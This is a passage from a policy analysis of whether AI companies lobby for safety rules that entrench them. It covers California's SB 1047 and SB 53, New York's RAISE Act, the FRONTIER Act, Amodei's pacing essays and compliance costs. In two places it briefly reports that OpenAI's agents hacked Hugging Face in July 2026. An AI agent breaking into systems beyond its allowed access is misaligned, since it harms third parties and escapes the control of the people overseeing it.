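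A former congressional staffer said large firms could benefit from having their existing practices written into law, because complying would cost them little and competitors would have to catch up.

The sample can't represent all experts, because it is small and the team found it partly through its own contacts. One of the three comments on competition is also out of date, because Anthropic now earns billions of dollars from its products. But later research also found more lobbying against rules than for them. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 articles published around the EU negotiations and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 cases that fitted their patterns of corporate capture, and the most common narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are red tape. The choice of events probably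 affected this result, because companies were fighting the EU's rules at the time.

Wei and colleagues also warn against taking public positions at face value. They cite press reports that many companies support regulation in public but are much less keen on it in private. They are equally suspicious of some people who complain of regulatory capture, including Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, because the complaint suits their own commercial interests.

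### California's SB 1047

The first serious American test of AI companies' positions on safety regulation came in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required precautions against catastrophe, mainly from developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have cost the largest developers money while leaving most start-ups alone. Most large companies opposed it, as would be expected if they cared only about their market position.

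OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should handle the risks it addressed. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta argued that developers would hesitate to release open models if they might be liable for what other people did with them. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against it on behalf of start-ups and open-source developers.

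Anthropic refused to support the first version. It asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to sue developers before any harm had occurred. After he accepted many of its requests, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, said California should probably pass the bill.

The former staffer's theory about existing practices might explain Anthropic's position, since the company had published its own safety policy in 2023 and a law requiring one would have changed little for it. But OpenAI and Google opposed the bill even though OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies by the summer of 2024. Anthropic could also have gained if the bill had made Meta stop releasing its best models, though its requests for changes that weakened the bill would be odd if that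 was its aim.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A bill that also covered smaller models would have been harder on small developers.

### SB 53 and the fight over state laws

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a milder bill that mainly required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it that September. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs complained that it risked squeezing out start-ups and entrenching the biggest companies.

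OpenAI neither endorsed SB 53 nor openly asked for a veto. In a public letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork" of state rules, which it compared to every state regulating transistors during the Space Race. The company had recently said it would sign the EU's code of practice for AI and had agreed to let a federal centre test its models. To avoid duplicate requirements, it proposed that California treat developers who had made these commitments as compliant with state law. This route is much easier for a company with staff in Brussels and Washington than for a start-up, though SB 53 placed its main duties on large developers anyway.

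By then the larger fight was over whether Congress should override state AI laws altogether. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for such an override in March 2025. Axios (2025) noted that month that the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft supported. Amodei publicly opposed it. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

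A single national law could help small developers, who can't afford lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules. But the 2025 ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with national ones. Companies that support such a ban are trying to escape regulation, the outcome most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared.

### Rival political committees

AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated jointly with his wife. It supports candidates who favour light national rules on AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for large AI developers and was running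 for Congress.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards. That same month, The New York Times reported that Meta was spending $65 million on state elections through its own committees.

| Funder or committee | Sum | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | Light national rules, few state ones |
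| Meta's committees | $65 million planned by February 2026 | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 | More safeguards for AI |

On these figures, the money given to oppose strict rules was more than nine times Anthropic's gift to Public First Action. The true ratio between the two sides is smaller, because Public First Action has other donors. All three sums also predate most of the 2026 campaign, and Brockman's donations were his own, not OpenAI's. Still, if the industry's richest people generally expected safety rules to make them richer, most of this money would probably have gone to groups that support such rules.

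Anthropic's gift could be an attempt to buy rules that suit it. But self-interest could explain Andreessen Horowitz's donations just as easily.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. According to Anthropic, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz were among 25 companies and other organisations that published a letter on 24 July asking Washington not to restrict open weights. They also wanted public help with computing power for start-ups and researchers.

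Most of the original signatories would profit from open models. The State of AI points out that Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if they all rent from a few providers. Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic was then the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

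Google and OpenAI signed the letter, though not every closed developer did, so closed developers don't always oppose open ones. But their signatures are weak evidence of what they want, because the letter didn't commit them to anything and they also release some open-weight models. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

Amodei said that he agreed with much of the letter. He objected to its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic wants pre-release tests to settle such questions. In place of a ban, Amodei proposed three measures:

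- stricter controls on selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's
- compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

A ban would have been the most direct way for Anthropic to stop Kimi K3 from taking its customers, but Amodei publicly called such bans the wrong remedy. This suggests that keeping those customers was not the company's only aim. However, chip controls and limits on distillation would hold back the same Chinese competitors.

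Of the demands, the one about distillation most obviously serves Anthropic's business. Distillation lets a developer build a good model with far fewer chips, and American companies also use it to compete with one another. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* argues that blocking it could turn a small, temporary lead into a large, lasting one. Amodei says the target is "industrial-scale" copying that helps an authoritarian state catch up with the United States. The signatories also accept legal action against unlawful copying of closed models, so the dispute is mostly about how much copying should be illegal. A broad rule against learning from a competitor's model could cripple American start-ups, while a rule limited to Chinese operations that break a company's terms of service would barely affect them.

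Amodei had already proposed the tests in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted compulsory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wanted the government to be able to block models that failed. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares regulatory capture to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. David Sacks argued that a testing agency would leave models waiting in "long queues" and handicap the United States against China, which wouldn't adopt the same rules.

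Sacks's point about China is a serious problem for the proposal. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. If only American developers had to take the tests, American open models could arrive late or not at all, while anyone could still download Chinese ones. That would hurt Meta and American start-ups without removing the danger. The law firm Mishcon de Reya took a similar view of restrictions on open models in general. It found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thought that limiting access might favour large companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

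### OpenAI asks for binding rules

OpenAI's position changed within a few months. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told Axios (2026) that AI companies needed light regulation and government contracts. In June the company published a plan for governing frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan's most developed part was its proposal to override state laws, and that it gave much less detail on how to measure risk or which models to cover. If Congress had adopted only the finished parts, OpenAI would have been free of state rules before national rules were worked out.

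By July, with Congress deadlocked, OpenAI was lobbying state by state for similar laws that could serve as a national standard, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane praised laws in California, New York and Illinois. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reported that OpenAI had endorsed Illinois' approach, including compulsory outside audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that has often criticised the company, was pleasantly surprised.

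On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, including common tests, independent assessments, better cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. It promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously lobbied against. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has backed a plan to require outside safety reviews of AI companies' technology.

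OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the California bills. The legislature had already passed all four, and Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two of them on the same day as the announcement. OpenAI could give up more through its request to Congress, because the rules would bind OpenAI itself. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI said the rules should apply only to the handful of companies that build the most powerful models and should not restrict open models.

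This proposal would not shut out small rivals, because its rules would not apply to them. But Lehane also wants the rules to depend on a model's capabilities, not the company's size. A small laboratory that trained a very capable model could then face the same duties as OpenAI, and the promise about open models would be hard to keep once an open model became that capable. The effect on competition would depend on thresholds that OpenAI left to Congress.

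OpenAI had reasons other than competition for changing its mind. In July its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other incidents followed. After such a scandal, a company might ask for regulation because it is frightened, because it expects regulation anyway and wants to influence it, or both.

### The pacing essays and the antitrust waiver

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on slowing down. It proposes three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states.

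Anthropic committed to the first step and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies, which could raise rivals' costs. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, or about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 rate. A frontier lab with $500 million in revenue would have to spend 40% of it to match that. But a small team of evaluators would cost far less, and the requirement wouldn't apply to start-ups that don't build frontier models. The effect on rivals would therefore depend largely on how a law defined the duty.

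*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Amodei was also proposing to slow down a race that Anthropic was winning. Amodei promises that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which any market leader would like. But if only the leaders slowed down, everyone else could catch up, including the developers of open models. Perhaps that is why Amodei says the most effective method is regulation that covers every American frontier company, and combines it with chip controls and action against distillation. These measures would protect the leaders' advantage, but they would also be necessary for a slowdown to improve safety rather than just change who was in front.

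President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* answered with Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. Both assume that Amodei's plan would have a large effect on profits, but they disagree about whether it would raise or lower them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and control the general pace at the frontier. A speed limit would constrain the leading companies most at first, because they are closest to automating AI research. It would also stop a newcomer from overtaking them by automating its own research. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said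 regulation should spare small companies that aren't working at the frontier.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law so that the companies could discuss limits. Such talks are legally risky because the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without considering the reasons for them. Lawfare warns that a detailed pact about when rivals will release products might be one of those. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety.

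### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they trace the coordination back to the July statement in which AI companies' employees asked for help to slow down.

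The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and public replies to an essay are weak evidence of one. Altman's reply didn't promise to slow anything by a particular amount. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says the other executives endorsed "variations" of the plan, which also suggests that they hadn't settled on terms.

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit don't dismiss the danger of AI as hype. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs accept that development should slow for safety but want each company to be accountable for its own conduct. They also say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

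An antitrust challenge to such requests would probably have failed. In the Pennington case, a dispute over coal miners' wages that Salop and Scheffman cite, the US Supreme Court held that competitors may jointly lobby the government even if they intend to eliminate competition. Four companies could therefore be breaking the law if they privately agreed to slow down, but they could legally ask Congress to slow down the whole industry. This makes legislation legally safer than a private pact, both for companies that sincerely want to slow down and for companies that want to form a cartel.

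### The White House accord

On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who had called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Amodei says it supports steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported.

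These promises put no duty on a start-up, so they can't shut one out directly. They are more useful to a company that wants to avoid a law, because a politician can point to them as proof that the industry is already acting. They may also influence later laws. Several experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought an earlier set of White House commitments, from 2023, had helped set the agenda for regulation. If Congress turned the new promises into duties for every developer, the six companies would already be complying.

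### Which predictions hold, and for whom

The table gives public positions only. A dash means that the company took no clear position or doesn't build such models.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Cautiously favourable after changes | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Wanted federal and EU commitments to count instead | Supported | – | Called it a positive step | Criticised |
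| Overriding state AI laws (2025) | Supported | Opposed the ten-year ban | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Open-weights letter (July 2026) | Signed after launch | Declined | Signed after launch | Signed at launch | Signed at launch |
| Compulsory national rules for the most capable models (2026) | Supported from September | Supported | – | – | – |
| Slower development (September 2026) | Supported | Proposed | Supported by the head of DeepMind | – | – |
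| Safety teams and outside auditors (December 2026) | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | – |

The prediction that closed developers will support safety rules fits only Anthropic well. Google opposed SB 1047 and wanted to override state laws, and OpenAI did not fit the prediction until mid-2026. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz mostly behaved as the theory predicts for open developers and their investors. But Meta is also one of the world's largest companies, so its opposition to SB 1047 is evidence against the idea that large firms in general want such rules.

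A large company acting only in its own interest should also oppose rules that cost it money and exempt its smaller rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed such rules in 2024. Anthropic did not, and OpenAI has since asked for similar rules at the national level. Either Anthropic and OpenAI care about something besides their market position, or they expect to gain in another way, perhaps by earning customers' trust or avoiding harsher laws later.

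OpenAI's reversal and Amodei's essays came soon after Kimi K3 threatened the two companies' sales, as the entrenchment claim would predict. But they also came soon after OpenAI's agents hacked another company, so the timing doesn't settle why the companies made their requests. Amodei had already asked the Senate for a "testing and auditing regime" in 2023, when Anthropic had little business to protect.

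Andrew Ng's accusation that large AI companies lobby for burdensome rules is too broad. It is mostly wrong about the industry before 2026, when the largest companies spent more effort on preventing or weakening rules. It is more plausible about two of Anthropic's requests, for limits on distillation and for a coordinated slowdown, because both could preserve the leading companies' advantage even if a law exempted every start-up from audits.

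## What AI safety laws cost small and open developers

The safety laws that Europe, California and New York have passed require very little of small AI developers. Open-weight developers can also comply with them, though Europe's law could cause them trouble. The critics have a better case on two other points. Thresholds fixed today may apply to smaller companies as training gets cheaper, and some American politicians want limits on the Chinese open-weight models that many start-ups rely on.

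### The rules in four laws

All four laws in the table measure a model partly by the computing power used to train it. This is counted in operations, each a single addition or multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The column for the EU's AI Act covers only its duties on general-purpose models. The column for SB 53 follows the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The column for the RAISE Act gives the amended version of the New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). SB 1047 is the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

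| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | About 10²³ operations for basic duties, 10²⁵ for heavier ones | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs |
| Main duties | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; above 10²⁵ also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Short report on each new model, incident reports; large developers also publish and follow a safety plan | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, no release if the risk is unreasonable |
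| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
| Open weights | Exempt from documentation below 10²⁵, no exemption above | No exemption, and no duty to recall copies | Same as SB 53 | No exemption; shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled |
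| People who modify a model | Covered if they use more than a third of the original computing power | Covered if they use 10²⁶ operations themselves | Fine-tuning counts towards the threshold | Separately covered above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million |

New York softened its law before it took effect. The first version defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, JD Supra reports. An amendment replaced this with California's revenue test and lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The revenue test is easier on start-ups, which can spend $100 million of their investors' money long before they earn $500 million a year.

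The EU's exemption for open models is limited. The figure of 10²³ and much of the detail come from guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Under these guidelines, a licence that restricts use by the number of users doesn't count as open source. Meta's Llama licence doesn't qualify because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Even a developer with a fully open licence needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

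SB 1047 would have been the hardest of the four on open developers. Before training a model, they would have needed the ability to shut it down, according to the official digest in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *California's SB 1047 AI safety law awaits Gov. Newsom approval* (2024). This requirement didn't cover copies on other people's machines, so the bill would not have banned open weights. But developers would also have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause a catastrophe, unless the modification used an enormous amount of computing power. Meta objected to this liability.

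SB 53 requires a large developer's safety plan to cover cybersecurity, but only for "unreleased model weights", so a company that gives its weights away doesn't break the law by failing to guard them.

### Who has to comply

A student who rents eight modern AI chips for a day to fine-tune a model would use about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations, if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The American threshold is about 360,000 times higher.

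On the natural reading of SB 53, the student would not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a model that was already over the threshold, and neither would a start-up that adapts an open model for its customers. The law adds the computing power used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold when training the model. The student and the start-up begin with the result of someone else's training.

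A start-up that trains its own model with more than 10²⁶ operations does have duties under SB 53, even if its revenue is below $500 million. Before or when it releases the model, it must publish a report with seven items:

- the company's website
- a way to contact the company
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

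Most developers already publish this information, and the law lets them include it in a longer document. A start-up must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. None of these duties requires an audit. Davis Polk notes that New York likewise reserves the heaviest duties, and their civil penalties, for large developers.

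A start-up can lose this protection if a large company buys it. SB 53 adds a developer's revenue to that of any company that controls it, so a small laboratory inside a large group counts as a large developer.

To see where open-weight developers stand, we can estimate a model's training operations as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

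6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This puts it above the EU's threshold for heavier duties but below the American one. If Meta trained an open model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have the same duties in California as OpenAI. Meta could meet those duties and still publish the weights.

The EU's AI Act could be harder for Meta to comply with. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers can't recall weights that others have downloaded, so a regulator that required every model to be recallable would in effect ban large open models, though the act doesn't oblige regulators to require this.

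Chinese open-weight models don't always reach the American threshold or the higher of the EU's two. Moonshot trained its 2025 model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the model uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token. The formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is enough to trigger the EU's basic duties but less than a third of its higher threshold. Newer models may well have crossed it. The American laws apply in principle to foreign developers too, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. An American open developer is therefore at greater risk from the same law than its Chinese competitor.

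The closed frontier laboratories must meet every duty in the table that is in force, but the extra work is modest because they were already doing much of it. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made safety plans an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough. This fits the theory that large firms benefit when a law adopts their existing practices. The benefit is small, though, if the only rivals that have to catch up earn more than $500 million a year.

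### What Congress might require

The main safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. In September, Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of duties, based on what a developer earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

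| Tier | Who is in it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model, incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Also a safety plan, registration and a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending | Also continuous assessment by a government-licensed verifier |

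Costs under this bill rise with a developer's size, which is the opposite of what the entrenchment claim implies. Developers must meet both revenue and spending thresholds to fall into either of the two upper tiers, so a laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. This spares newcomers the higher costs, but it is a rather careless way to handle safety.

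Two provisions could still hurt small developers. Penalties for reporting failures can reach $1 million per violation per day, with no reduction for small companies, so a start-up that published a report ten days late could in theory owe $10 million. The Secretary of Commerce could also order any frontier developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with the possibility of renewal. A start-up with one model might not survive a suspension that a large company could get through on revenue from its other products.

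The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment. A company that wanted to release a closed model's weights would have to publish a new report first, but it wouldn't need permission. The bill's definition of a frontier developer is slightly less clear than California's. It requires the model to have been trained with enough computing power, but doesn't explicitly say that the developer must have used that much itself. This could worry start-ups that fine-tune very large open models, though Congress could clarify it with one sentence.

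Anthropic has made three proposals since June. One of them, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models, hire an independent evaluator and maintain strong security, and the government could block dangerous releases.

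In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that to block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would register with the department but wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. That would be bad for safety, but it would keep audits cheap for smaller companies. A company that wanted a law to crush its rivals seems unlikely to have written this draft.

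Amodei's principles of 30 November go much further. Hot Air summarises them as follows:

- Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally, not just before release.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test it for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
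- Outside evaluators with the same access as employees would work inside every frontier company.
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable model to improve its next frontier models.
- An agency would set safety and security requirements for each level of capability, and could block models that didn't meet them even if no disaster was imminent.

Amodei says these rules would fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, sees that as the problem. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam argues that when only companies with "armies of lawyers" have to follow the rules, the incumbents can write them and "close the club behind them". A start-up might have no compliance costs until it becomes good enough to threaten Anthropic, then face testing, resident evaluators and possible delays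 all at once. The FRONTIER Act's tiers make this change more gradual, and a law based on Amodei's principles could do the same.

The effect on open developers would depend mostly on the security requirements. If a company had to protect the weights of its most capable models from theft, it couldn't publish them. If a model only had to pass a test for dangerous abilities, including after someone had removed its safeguards, a harmless open model could pass. The waiting period would also probably delay open releases, since a company can't stop strangers from using a published model to build the next one.

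In passages that Zvi quotes, Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability law and wants courts to assign responsibility according to fault. Fault-based liability is milder for open developers than strict liability for every modified copy, because a developer could defend itself in court by showing that it had taken reasonable care. It would still have to pay for that defense.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The ban would affect the leading companies first, since they are closest to building such a system.

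### How a fixed threshold catches smaller developers

A legal threshold set in computing operations stays the same while the price of an operation falls. If a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. If the price falls by 30% a year, the same run costs $23 million after five years. The cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations, Anthropic's proposed threshold, would fall from $14 million to about $2.3 million, which many start-ups could afford.

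David Sacks raised this objection to Anthropic's draft bill in October, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Hot Air points out that today's frontier models take about 10²⁷ operations to train, so 10²⁵ is only 1% of that. This is a fair description of computing power, but Anthropic's June proposal would exempt a start-up with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending, however much computing power it used. Sacks's warning is right only about a bill without such an exemption.

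Lawmakers can also update the thresholds. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consult the open-source community among others. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so a regulator who wanted more power could not lower them to cover small developers.

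A compute threshold could also leave dangerous models outside the law. Better training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so a future model trained with 10²⁵ operations could be dangerous. SB 1047's additional test of $100 million in training costs would also have released developers from the law as training got cheaper, whether or not their models were safe. Any threshold based on size gives up some safety to lower costs for small firms. A capability test would avoid this, but more developers would have to pay for testing.

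### Estimates of what compliance costs

Most published cost estimates are forecasts, and they vary widely. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average system worth €170,000. Independent verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. The figures came from a study by consultants and the think tank CEPS, who estimated the hours each requirement would take and multiplied them by wages.

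The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that is often critical of technology regulation, used the same study to argue that a small company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Most of the difference between the two figures arises because the think tank included the full cost of creating a quality-management system, a set of written procedures for controlling how a company builds its products. A medical device maker usually has such a system already, but a software start-up may not, so both figures could be right for different companies.

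Neither is very informative about frontier models, which fall under other parts of the act. For *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute had several language models read New York's RAISE bill and estimate the hours of work it would require. Their estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, and fewer after that. At $150 an hour, the rough cost is between $165,000 and $420,000, or less than 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Language models are not a reliable source for such numbers, and the estimate predates the amendments. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be under 1% of that company's revenue.

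Audits would cost more. A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's middle tier would be spending about $333 million a year on AI development, so a $2 million yearly audit would be 0.6% of that. Computing power would be a far larger obstacle than audits for anyone trying to catch up with OpenAI.

Delay could be much more expensive than paperwork. Suppose a company with $600 million in yearly revenue expects a new model to raise sales by half. Each month of waiting for a government test would cost it $25 million in sales. Estimates based on hours of staff time leave out the cost of delay, which matters most for proposals like Amodei's that would let the government hold a model back.

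### What Europe's data protection law did to small firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied example of a digital rule that hurt small firms. It made companies responsible for how they collect and use personal data and set fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It found that GDPR, the EU's privacy law, drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. The paper's economic model suggested that, in the long run, consumers' use of apps and the benefit they got from them would be about a third lower than without the law. Because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will be popular,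 fewer launches also mean fewer popular apps.

The study relies heavily on timing. The law affected nearly every app in the store at once, leaving no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison, so other market changes around 2018 may have contributed to the results. The long-run figure also depends on the model's assumptions.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for tools such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after the law took effect. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of these suppliers for EU visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%.

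Economists usually measure market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the total is 3,000. If the smallest leaves and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size, the total rises 19%, to about 3,580. The change that Johnson and colleagues measured was therefore similar in size to the effect of losing the smallest of these four firms.

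By the end of 2018, the changes in supplier use and concentration had faded across the market as a whole, although they persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a website can add a supplier back within minutes, but an app that wasn't built in 2018 may never be built.

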